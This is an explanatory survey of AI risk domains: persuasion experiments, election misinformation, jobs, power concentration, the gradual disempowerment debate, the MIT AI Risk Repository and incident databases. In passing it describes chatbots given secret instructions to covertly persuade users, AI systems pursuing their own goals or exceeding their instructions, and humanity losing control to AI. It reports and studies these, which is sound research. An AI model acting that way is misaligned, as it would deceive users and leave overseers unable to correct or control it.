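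Something like the early steps happened in Australia without any advanced AI. From the mid-2010s the government used an automated welfare scheme, later known as Robodebt, that calculated debts as if people had earned the same amount every fortnight of the year, and it demanded money that many of them did not owe. In 2019 the government conceded in court that the method was unlawful, and it later agreed to refund about 470,000 debts. The case shows how much harm an agency can do when it stops checking individual decisions. But claimants, lawyers and a court did stop the scheme after several years, which is a reason to doubt the later steps, because a catastrophe would require those institutions to fail too.

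### Elections and public debate

Suppose hundreds of millions of people rely on a few chatbots, and whoever controls one of them, whether its maker, a government or an intruder, instructs it to nudge users towards a political party. The party's politicians win and protect the arrangement that helped them. One stolen election would be serious, but voters could reverse it at the next. If the manipulation continues, the country may still hold elections, but voters can no longer remove the people in charge.

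How plausible this is depends partly on how persuasive chatbots are, and two large experiments from 2026 seem at first to disagree. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to British adults for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions. Signing required a name and email address. In the second of the paper's two studies, these people were 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted about something neutral. The effect was concentrated among people who already sympathised, so the models were mostly getting supporters to act. Packing the conversation with information, which *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied as a way to change opinions, was the least effective of eight approaches at getting signatures.

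Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could persuade people during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. That group's opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a different group that had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. Velez and colleagues estimate that in a ballot on the question, the secret campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 point, which they could not distinguish from zero, and the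 open conversation by 21 points.

The secret campaign failed partly because users seldom gave the chatbot an opening to bring up basic income. Even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to steer users towards economics, 40 percent of the group never saw a mention of basic income. But users who gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded, so a passing remark is probably a weak way to change minds. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did, and they were less willing to recommend it.

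Together, the experiments suggest that chatbots are persuasive in political conversations, but that people rarely have such conversations with them. This is fairly good evidence against the idea that someone could quietly take over public opinion by altering one instruction to a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about a company that trains a model specifically to persuade, or about an AI companion that someone has confided in for years. Velez and colleagues tested neither, and they point out that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

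### Shared knowledge

People can also lose the ability to check what is true, which is a different harm from being persuaded of something false. As faked recordings and documents become cheap to make, people learn to distrust real ones, and a politician caught on tape can call the tape a fake. When readers ask chatbots instead of visiting newspapers, the newspapers have less money for reporting, and the chatbots then have less reporting to draw on. Kasirzadeh adds that fakes mimicking friends and relatives could also undermine trust in private messages. If this goes far enough, a society can't establish the facts it has to act on, such as whether an epidemic is spreading or who won an election, even though most people want to know.

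Researchers have mostly measured a narrower problem: how often chatbots get facts about voting wrong. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) tested six chatbots in June 2026 with questions about voting in ten American states. Of the English answers to ordinary voters' questions, 29 percent were incomplete, outdated or wrong, and 12 percent could have seriously misled a voter. Meta's chatbot twice gave the date of the election as 4 November, a day late. In Spanish, 55 percent of answers were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent in English. These figures probably overstate the national problem, because the researchers chose states with recent legal changes and disputes. They also asked each question only once.

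Other counts vary with what the testers looked for. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots sent voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), published just before the midterm elections, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates as well as getting facts about voting wrong.

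All these tests compare chatbots with the truth. To judge harm to a whole society, it is more useful to compare them with what people would have used instead, and chatbots do much better on that comparison. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* describes trials in which 2,858 people researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups' knowledge improved by almost exactly the same amount, even when the researchers had told the chatbot to be persuasive. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots rejected most false stories spread by foreign states and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. The chatbots that de la Fuente and colleagues tested also refuted most of the false claims they were given.

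A wrong polling date can make someone miss their chance to vote, but these results don't look like the start of a general loss of knowledge. However, the tests assess chatbot answers one at a time, so they could miss the effect of millions of people asking the same few systems. Those people can all make the same mistake on the same day, whereas the errors of thousands of newspapers and neighbours partly cancel out.

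### Employment

The employment pathway starts when firms stop hiring beginners because AI can do the simple work. As the systems improve, the firms need fewer experienced people as well. Wages fall, households spend less, and governments collect less income tax just as more people need help. This would become a catastrophe if most people could never again do work that anyone would pay for, and had to live on whatever the owners of the machines or the government chose to give them. A country can recover from high unemployment alone, as the United States did after 1933, when about a quarter of its workers were unemployed.

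The best evidence of an effect so far concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider, and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent in relative terms, while that of experienced workers had held steady. The losses were concentrated where AI does the work itself instead of helping a person do it. Their update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reported that the gap had widened to 19 percent by August, but still found no widespread loss of jobs.

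Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found a similar pattern in unemployment. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young, because people are taking longer to find work, not because more are losing it. This is what one would expect if firms were hiring less but firing at the usual rate.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026. Recent graduates did no worse than in earlier summers, or than older graduates and young people without degrees, even counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This finding and Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result can both be true if graduates who can't get a job in software take one somewhere else. The two results may also have different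 causes. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation allows remote work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues' result holds when they exclude such occupations.

None of this comes close to the end state, but healthy employment figures would be less reassuring than they seem. In one simplified model, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, and then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, good wages in the early years would be weak evidence about wages later.

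### Concentrated power

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate with them. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had seized power in Moscow gave up after three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove that obstacle. A leader with automated surveillance could find opponents before they organised, and one with autonomous weapons would not have to worry about soldiers refusing orders.

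Power could also concentrate without a coup. If AI does most of the work, its owners receive most of the income and can spend it on lobbying, media and candidates, who then write rules that favour the owners. Either route ends with a small group in power that nobody can remove. Grey and Segerie classify a totalitarian regime of this kind as an existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction, because humanity would never recover from it.

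Researchers have almost no direct measurements of this pathway. They can't experiment with coups, and figures on wealth or market share are only weak evidence of who could defy whom. The case for taking it seriously is based on history, since rulers who needed few of their subjects have often treated the rest badly.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues extend this reasoning from rulers to society as a whole. They argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over its future even without a coup, a sudden jump in AI capabilities, or a power-seeking AI system.

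Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's labour, thought and cooperation, so a state that treats its citizens badly enough weakens itself. Kulveit and colleagues think this second reason may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't depend on its people in this way.

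In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 percent of national income for more than a century. People mostly earn the money they spend by working. If AI does the work more cheaply, wages end, and household spending gradually stops determining what the economy produces. States would also come to depend less on their citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue need little from taxpayers and tend to give them less say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in the same position, and it could also use AI to replace the police and officials whom even an oil state needs.

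| System | How people steer it on purpose | Why it has needed them anyway | If people lose most of their influence | If they lose nearly all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Strikes, boycotts, choices about what to buy and where to work | Workers make the goods and spend their wages on them | They stay prosperous, but AI systems decide most of what the economy produces | AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials |
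| Culture | Education, criticism, moderation of content | Ideas spread through people, so ideas that ruin their believers tend to die out | Human art thrives in a niche while AI systems produce most culture | Ideas that harm people spread among AI systems that don't need human believers |
| States | Elections, public consultations, protest | Citizens pay taxes, serve in the forces and staff the offices | They still vote, but votes barely affect what AI-run agencies do | The state treats them as a threat or a nuisance, and they cannot resist |

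Competition makes growing reliance on AI hard to stop. A company that insists on human oversight of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a cautious country falls behind its rivals. Young people stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes it more likely that machines will.

Kulveit and colleagues think the obvious remedies, which use one system to repair another, can backfire. If a government taxes AI profits to pay everyone an income, people's basic needs are met, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it, just when it needs their approval least. If the government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they read and hear.

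*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. By that test, humanity could be permanently disempowered while still numerous and prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could even lead to extinction, since keeping people alive takes resources that an economy run by AI might use for other things.

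Nobody has tested the whole argument, and it is hard to see how anyone could. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes an earlier stage that researchers might be able to observe, in which people with AI assistants compete with people without them, before AI systems compete with people directly. If the people with assistants win but mostly defer to the AI's judgements, important work could gradually stop reflecting what people value, even while humans are still nominally doing it.

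### Replies to the argument

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, gives the most detailed reply in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of notes he calls very rough. He accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own things. If AI systems do all the work and own nothing, all the income goes to the humans who own the companies and land. That world would be extremely unequal, but some people would still control it.

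Ownership may be less secure than this suggests, because property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and in this scenario the state no longer needs most of its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Davidson's main objection is that the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would see that they were losing power and could agree to stop it, provided their AI systems did what they wanted and told them the truth. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power, even though AI does as its makers intend, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He therefore treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to think about those two dangers, not as an important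 risk of its own.

Defenders of the argument can answer that people at the top often serve their institutions more than they command them. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of the King, who has no say in how the government spends it. But the example is weaker than it looks, because English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

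Davidson is more convincing about the most powerful people, but the disagreement matters less for everyone else, because most of humanity would lose its influence either way.

Another reply is that losing control might be good. Davidson thinks that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, who are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's (2025) forum post announcing the paper, suggested that a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. He also cites the decline of the aristocracy, which few people regret. But other people gained from that decline, which is why few regret it. Whether gains to AI systems would count in the same way is an ethical question that a list of possible harms can't settle.

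Davidson also expects that if the problem develops slowly, people will have time to respond, with help from AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful about armed forces, where small losses of human control might go undetected until people have already given up their authority.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe societies that slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He argues that they include only feedback loops that make things worse, whereas people who feel threatened by a technology organise, strike and vote against it. But he also warns that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives, just as a rumour can start a run on a healthy bank.

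This criticism is fair, but it applies mainly to the early years. Workers can strike only while somebody needs their work, so opposition is most likely to succeed before most of the harm is visible.

### Why these domains resist listing, measurement and law

These domains are hard to list separately because they affect one another. Mass unemployment weakens voters, which lets power concentrate, and those who hold it shape what people hear. People also tend to replace an unfamiliar danger with one they already know. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, a follow-up to the original paper on gradual disempowerment, describes researchers who follow the economic part of the argument but avoid its implications for states and culture, or who treat the whole argument as a version of a better-known scenario.

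Measurement is difficult because there is no agreed standard for a healthy society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, the share of popular content that people create, and the complexity of legislation. These measures are sensible, but they mostly show how much people use AI. If AI makes half of a company's decisions, its managers might have more time to think or might have become irrelevant, and the number would be the same in both cases. Kulveit and colleagues list telling these cases apart as an unsolved research problem.

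Laws usually apply only when someone has done something. Under California's law, prosecutors can look for an incident, a developer, and a number of casualties or a dollar amount of damage. Gradual disempowerment has no such incident, and every step towards it may be legal, such as a firm automating its accounts, a minister asking a chatbot for advice, or a student choosing not to study law. Grey and Segerie observe that responsibility is spread over so many people that the usual ways of holding someone accountable don't work. This helps explain why governance documents contain little about these domains.

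For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced AI, much like the control of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. These bodies could act without first proving that a catastrophe was under way, but it would be hard to decide when they should act because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are.

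### Should they be on the list?

There is a reasonable case for leaving these domains out of an inventory of catastrophic risks. The measured effects are small so far, and societies have recovered from depressions, propaganda and dictatorships. People also disagree more about political harms than about blackouts, and a party that loses an election may call the result a collapse of public debate. A government with legal powers to prevent "catastrophic" harm to information could use them to silence its critics. Countries already have labour, electoral and competition law, and an inventory that covered every social problem would do little to help readers set priorities.

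The case for including these domains is stronger than the case for leaving them out, mainly because people rely on them to repair all the others. A country with working courts, honest elections and reliable news can recover from a blackout or a financial crash and punish those responsible, but it may not be able to recover from losing the courts, elections and news themselves. Leaving out harms that are hard to count would also bias the list towards sudden disasters, and by the time clear measurements exist, there could be nobody with the power to act on them.

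The objections do show that the wording of an entry matters. "Misinformation" and "unemployment" are poor entries, because both exist in every society and neither term specifies what would make it a catastrophe. "Citizens can no longer remove their government" is much better, because people of different parties could agree on whether it had happened, and voters could not undo the loss at the next election.

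## How is an inventory built from existing research and recorded incidents?

The quickest way to make a list of AI risks is to collect the lists other people have made and merge them. The merged list will include risks that any one group would have overlooked, but it will still omit any risk that every earlier list left out.

The largest inventory of this kind is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland. Its 24 categories are the risks that Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes how the database was built in enough detail for a reader to see where each step could go wrong.

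### Finding the lists

On 4 April 2024, the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic papers, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for English-language papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI, one of the words "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", and one of the words "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They collected 17,288 records, including papers found through citations and experts.

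Two people labelled a small random sample of the papers as relevant or irrelevant. A program learned from their labels and kept moving the remaining papers most likely to be relevant to the top of the pile. The two people stopped screening once they had met several conditions, including 50 irrelevant papers in a row, which left 9,343 records that no person had screened.

The team also had four key papers that any good search should find. The program found three of them but ranked the fourth several thousand papers lower, which the team attributed to a bug. A different program placed the missing paper among its first two suggestions, and the team continued screening with that program. The check exposed the problem, but it could only detect missing papers that the team already knew about.

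The team included only documents whose main purpose was to propose a structured classification of AI risks, and which covered more than one industry, place and kind of risk. These criteria are reasonable for a general catalogue, but they are a serious limitation for anyone who wants a list of domains. They would exclude a detailed study of how AI might black out a power grid or start a bank run, so electricity and finance could enter the Repository only if a more general document mentioned them.

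The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search and 13 from checking what each chosen document cites and which later papers cite it. The other 9 came from experts, some of whom had written documents already chosen.

The team continues to seek suggestions by emailing each new document's authors, running a public form and asking people at meetings. By December 2025 these requests had brought in 122 more suggestions, of which the team accepted 31. In total, more than half of the 74 documents now in the Repository came from recommendations. Another team could rerun the search and get much the same papers, but its recommendations would come from different people. The recommendations probably still improved the Repository, because academic indexes are poor at finding government and company reports. One late addition was a 2023 British government paper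 on the most advanced AI, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

### Copying out the risks

Five people then copied each risk from the chosen documents into a spreadsheet, along with its name, description and page number. They kept the original wording so that anyone who doubts an entry can look it up. The first version, in August 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. By April 2025 there were 1,612 from 65 documents, and the 2026 article has 1,725 from 74.

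These totals count rows in a spreadsheet, and many rows describe the same worry. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a longer preprint of the article, reports that 59 percent of the documents mention the loss of privacy. Long documents also contribute more rows than short ones. The nine documents the team added in April 2025 brought in about 600 risks, more than a third of the total at the time.

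Some rows don't describe risks. One was just "governance - regulation", with no explanation of how regulation could do harm. When the team sorted the 1,725 rows by cause, they discarded 87 like this and set aside another 136 that gave too little information.

### Trying an old classification on new data

To sort the rest, the team used *best-fit framework synthesis*, a method from health research. Reviewers pick an existing classification that looks suitable and try to fit every item into it. They then study the items that don't fit, change the categories to include them, and repeat until nearly everything fits.

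Carroll, Booth and Cooper (2011), in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis*, used the method to review 20 papers on how adults feel about taking substances that might prevent bowel cancer. They began with 14 themes from an existing model and added more when the papers raised matters it had left out. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, thought the method especially suitable for urgent policy questions. The method is fast, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting classification shapes the final one.

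They needed two classifications because some documents sorted risks by how they arise and others by the harm they do. For causes, they started with Yampolskiy's early scheme, which sorted dangerous AI by timing and cause. The coders found "cause" too broad to apply, so they replaced it with "actor". An expert then objected that "actor" confused agents with tools, since people use guns to kill but a gun is not an actor, and the term was changed to "entity".

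The finished *causal taxonomy* classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intended, and whether it happened before or after release. Each criterion has an "other" option for risks that are mixed or unclear. When a swindler clones the voice of a victim's relative, for example, a human causes the harm intentionally and after release.

For harms, the team started with a 2022 classification of risks from language models by Laura Weidinger and others, which had six areas. One coder tried it on 100 risks. Most of the risks that didn't fit were about AI systems failing or misbehaving, security holes in AI systems, or races between developers, so the team added a seventh area and several new subcategories. The coder then tried the expanded version on another 100 risks, and finally on the remaining 577. The result is the *domain taxonomy*, shown here with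 the share of documents in the 2025 preprint that mention each domain.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; attacks on AI systems | 68% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 46% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud and manipulation | 71% |
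| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of human agency | 49% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; inequality and worse jobs; devalued human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 76% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 75% |

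The expert survey's use of this list showed that it mixes domains with sources of harm and AI capabilities. If hackers used AI to black out a region, the blackout would go in the subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, along with pandemics and nerve gas. If a faulty AI system caused the same blackout, it would go under lack of robustness. The list has no subdomain for electricity, water or finance, partly because the team's starting point was language models in 2022, which did little except produce text.

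Slattery and colleagues revised the taxonomy until it could hold all the relevant risks. This is a fairly weak test, because a category as broad as "governance failure" can include almost anything. A stronger test would be to give new risks to people outside the team and see whether they sorted them in the same way, but the team says it has not done a formal study of this kind. Carroll, Booth and colleagues, who invented the method, included "testing" the finished synthesis among its specified features in *"Best fit" framework synthesis* (2013).

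### How much of the ground each list covers

The average document mentions 8 of the 24 subdomains. The broadest in the preprint's count is a 2024 catalogue by Rokas Gipiškis and others, which covers 19. The maximum is 20 in the 2026 article, probably because the preprint's totals leave out the subdomain for multi-agent risks, which the team had just added.

Slattery and colleagues worry that partial lists leave gaps in how companies and governments manage risk. That concern is fair when a company uses a short list as its only checklist, but some lists are short on purpose. The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues covers only 6 subdomains because it is about catastrophes, and adding lesser harms such as profanity and plagiarism would not have improved it.

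Some subdomains are covered much more often than others. In the 2025 preprint, 63 percent of documents mention unfair discrimination and 57 percent mention cyberattacks and weapons, but only 25 percent mention dangerous capabilities, 21 percent competitive dynamics, and 16 percent the loss of a shared reality. Two documents, or 3 percent, mention the welfare of AI systems.

### A review limited to large-scale risks

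The Repository uses the same kind of entry for a chatbot's bad language as for a man-made pandemic. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers only harm to whole societies or economies. It takes the term "systemic risk" from the EU's AI Act, which uses it for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. In finance, the term usually means the risk that one failure could bring down a whole system of connected firms.

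They tested two searches, one for papers that contained words such as "systemic" and "risk" anywhere in the record, and one for exact phrases such as "systemic risk" or "existential harm". About 25 percent of the results for exact phrases were relevant, against 13 percent for separate words, so they chose the phrases, which saved a lot of reading. But this search would have missed a paper that described the collapse of a banking system without using any of the phrases, and they could not tell from the trial how many such papers there were.

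The search found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which is more thorough than having a program screen thousands of records. They kept 112 for a closer check and included 86. Documents did not have to contain a classification, as they did for the Repository, so a study of a single danger could be included.

Uuk and colleagues drew 13 categories of systemic risk from the 86 documents: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security and warfare. They separately listed 50 sources of these risks, including "automation bias", the habit of trusting a machine's answer without checking it, and "algorithmic monoculture", in which many institutions depend on the same few models and therefore fail together.

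This list separates harms from their sources, which makes it a better list of domains than the Repository's. Democracy, information and the economy are things that people could lose, whatever the cause. The economy category includes instability in the financial system. Infrastructure still has no category of its own, although the AI Act gives "disruptions of critical sectors" as an example of a systemic risk.

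The separation is not complete, since the "control" category covers AI acting against human interests because of misalignment, and misaligned objectives are also listed among the sources. Some of the 50 sources are nearly the same, such as the ability to persuade and the widespread use of persuasion tools, so the total depends a good deal on how finely the team divided them. Uuk and colleagues call the taxonomy a first version based on a rapid review and say that a fuller analysis was under way.

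They also say that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident. This may be true, but their search phrases included "societal impact", which would bring in many papers on gradual change, so it is safer to treat the claim as a finding about the literature they collected.

### What the counts measure

Uuk and colleagues list their categories in alphabetical order and take no position on how plausible any of them is. The Repository does not record likelihood or severity either. Unfair discrimination appears in 63 percent of documents and the loss of a shared reality in 16 percent, but these figures only show what people wrote about. Discrimination by AI has already happened many times and is fairly easy to study, which are good reasons to write about it but do not make it more likely than other harms to cause a catastrophe.

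The percentages also change with the sample. In the first version of the Repository, AI systems were the cause of 51 percent of the risks and humans were the cause of 34 percent. By 2026 the figures were 42 and 38 percent, most likely because the team had added 31 documents by different people. A policymaker who used the early figures to judge where the danger lay would have given too much weight to which papers the team found first.

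Agreement between lists would be stronger evidence if the lists were independent, but many aren't. Of the 65 documents in the 2025 version, 20 were narrative surveys of earlier work and 7 were systematic reviews, so at least 27 drew mainly on other people's work. Another 25 did not explain their method in any detail. Three of the 65 are successive versions of similar lists with Weidinger as first author, and each counts as a separate document.

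The 2021 version of Weidinger's list was also the most cited document in the collection, with 1,106 citations by March 2025. Later writers may well have borrowed its headings. If they did, their risks would naturally fit the taxonomy that the MIT team had built from Weidinger's. The number of risks more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, yet the team needed only one new subdomain. This could mean that the taxonomy is nearly complete, or that the new lists mostly repeated the old ones. Tracing which lists copied from which, and counting each group of related lists once, would help show which explanation is right.

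Uuk and colleagues' review is not a fully independent check on the Repository either. Risto Uuk and Peter Slattery worked on both projects, and the MIT team later added the review's systemic-risk taxonomy to the Repository's sources.

Slattery and colleagues acknowledge several other weaknesses. Only one person extracted each risk and only one coded it, so errors and personal judgement could easily have affected the results. The team read only English-language sources. Most of the 65 source documents do not define "risk", and only eight do so explicitly. The coders followed the original wording, so they attributed a risk to the AI system if the document used a phrase like "the model generates", even if the writer thought the developers were responsible. The database also doesn't separate intermediate problems, such as a badly trained model, from the harm that reaches people. Slattery and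 colleagues warn that including a risk does not mean endorsing it.

These weaknesses matter less if people use the Repository as an index. Someone drafting a list can check the 24 subdomains, notice one they had forgotten and find the pages where others describe it. The Repository becomes misleading when people rank risks by the number of entries under each heading.

### What recorded incidents add

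An inventory can also start from things that have gone wrong. The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Its *List of taxonomies* has three schemes for sorting them. One comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington, and includes the sector in which the system was used. Another records the system's purpose, the technology it used and how it failed, which is useful for working out risk pathways. The third is an older version of the MIT taxonomy, with 23 subdomains. According to the database, a program assigned the MIT labels, so some are probably wrong.

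Researchers have also built new lists from such records. Li and others (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents involving generative AI by the kind of harm, how it came about and who suffered it. A 2024 report from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, did something similar with 135 chatbot incidents and matched the risks to possible remedies. The MIT team added both lists to the Repository in December 2025.

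Starting from incidents rather than the literature lets an inventory include harms that nobody predicted, as long as somebody reported them. Incident records can also show who was hurt and which safeguards failed, whereas many entries copied from papers are only a phrase long.

*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (Michaels, Saeri and Slattery, 2026) presents a website that shows risks from the literature, recorded incidents and government documents side by side under each of the 24 subdomains. A user can look for subdomains with many papers and few incidents, or the reverse. Many incidents and few papers would be a good reason to do more research. Many papers and few incidents are harder to interpret, because the researchers may have exaggerated the danger or the harm may not have happened yet. Michaels and colleagues point out that the comparison is also rough, because each incident has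 only one label even when it belongs under several. If criminals used a faked video of a minister to steal money, the case might count only as fraud and not as false information.

The most serious limitation is that a record of past events cannot include a catastrophe that has never happened, and could never include human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it. The absence of a catastrophe from the record also proves very little. General-purpose chatbots have been in wide use for about four years. If there had been a 20 percent chance each year of an AI disaster that killed a million people, the chance of getting through all four years without one would be about 41 percent (0.8⁴). We therefore can't use a clean record this short to distinguish a very high risk from a tiny one. The record also comes from years when AI systems were weaker than they are now.

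Incident databases also miss much of what does happen. A case usually gets in because somebody noticed it and made it public, so secret military failures and frauds that victims never discover are likely to be missing. Gradual disempowerment would leave no single incident to record.

Incidents are most useful as evidence about the early steps of a risk pathway, such as how often AI agents exceed their instructions.

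## How can domains be derived from how AI systems and societies work?

Earlier lists and past incidents can't reveal a danger that is missing from both, so some researchers choose their categories first, by dividing an AI system into its features or a society into the things people depend on. They then look for dangers in each category by working out how the AI system could harm those things.

### Borrowing from nuclear engineering

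*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed method of this kind. Engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how likely a complex system is to fail and how bad the failure would be. The technique became prominent during the Apollo space programme, and nuclear engineers use it to find the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core. If a cooling system has two pumps, they can estimate how often each one fails, how often both fail together, and what happens next.

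AI models are harder to analyse because nobody can take one apart into pumps and valves with known failure rates. Models also do things their designers didn't plan, and people keep finding new uses for them. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore study *aspects* instead of components. An aspect is a feature of the AI system, or of the world around it, that could play a part in causing harm. There are four categories:

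- **Capabilities** are what the system can do, such as planning or using software tools.
- **Domain knowledge** is what it knows about high-risk subjects, such as biology or computer security.
- **Affordances** are what its surroundings let it do, including its access to networks and money and the number of copies running.
- **Impact domains** are the parts of human life and nature that suffer the harm.

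A model may know how a water utility's controllers work and be able to plan an attack on them, but it can't carry out the attack until somebody gives it a connection to the utility or it finds one. The first three categories describe where a risk pathway starts, and the fourth describes where it ends. This separates causes from effects, which many lists mix together.

The taxonomy has five levels, from broadest to narrowest: categories, groups, aspects, clusters of similar hazards, and single hazards. For example, the category of impact domains contains the group "societal", which contains the aspect "societal infrastructure and institutions". One hazard under that aspect is a critical failure of the power grid caused by AI. Wisakanto and colleagues intend the top three levels to be comprehensive. The bottom two contain only examples, and assessors have to add hazards that suit the system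 they are studying.

The taxonomy's impact domains, slightly reworded, are:

| Individuals | Society | Biosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily structure | Infrastructure and institutions | Biodiversity and the structure of ecosystems |
| Biological processes | Collective psychology and knowledge | Ecosystem processes and life cycles |
| Psychology and thinking | Use and distribution of resources | Distribution and consumption of resources |
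| Economic position and opportunities | Privacy and security standards | Ecological thresholds and resilience |
| Privacy and security | Collective autonomy and governance | Adaptation of species |
| Autonomy and agency | Social cohesion and cultural norms | Global dynamics of the biosphere |

The biosphere column is the most useful addition, since many AI risk lists give nature a single entry, usually about data centres' energy use. Dividing nature into parts helps identify more specific dangers. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system optimises a microbe for farming, and the microbe spreads, crowds out native organisms and disrupts an ecosystem's nutrient cycle.

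The society column is less helpful as a list of domains. Power stations and courts share an entry, although they fail in very different ways. The paper puts its example of destabilised financial markets under individuals' economic opportunities and its example of failing emergency services under individuals' bodies, apparently because the taxonomy sorts by who is ultimately harmed. A finance ministry looking under "society" could therefore miss the financial markets example.

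To summarise an assessment, assessors regroup their scenarios under six broader headings: social fabric, the economy, critical infrastructure, governance, the environment and public health. These headings are much closer to a usable list of domains, but they have the least structural justification of any part of the inventory because the paper doesn't derive them from the taxonomy.

### Finding hazards in each aspect

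The taxonomy is mostly a set of places to look. Wisakanto and colleagues add three exercises for finding hazards in them.

In *bottleneck analysis*, an assessor takes one aspect of an AI system at a time and supposes that it is the only thing preventing some harm. The assessor raises that aspect to the highest level plausible for the system, keeps everything else the same, and asks what harm becomes possible. For example, the assessor might ask what new things a model that gives good medical advice could do if it could also make telephone calls. The assessor can also apply the exercise to society by leaving the AI unchanged and supposing that people have become much worse at telling true reports from false ones. A model that is fairly harmless today might then be dangerous.

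*Competence-incompetence analysis* covers hazards in which the AI succeeds at something people don't want, such as devising a new fraud, and hazards in which it fails at something they do want, such as running a power plant safely. Standard tests mostly measure failures, because a tester can compare an answer with the correct one. Wisakanto and colleagues expect the unwanted successes to do more harm. They also want assessors to consider mixtures, such as an AI system that is excellent at carrying out plans but poor at noticing their side effects.

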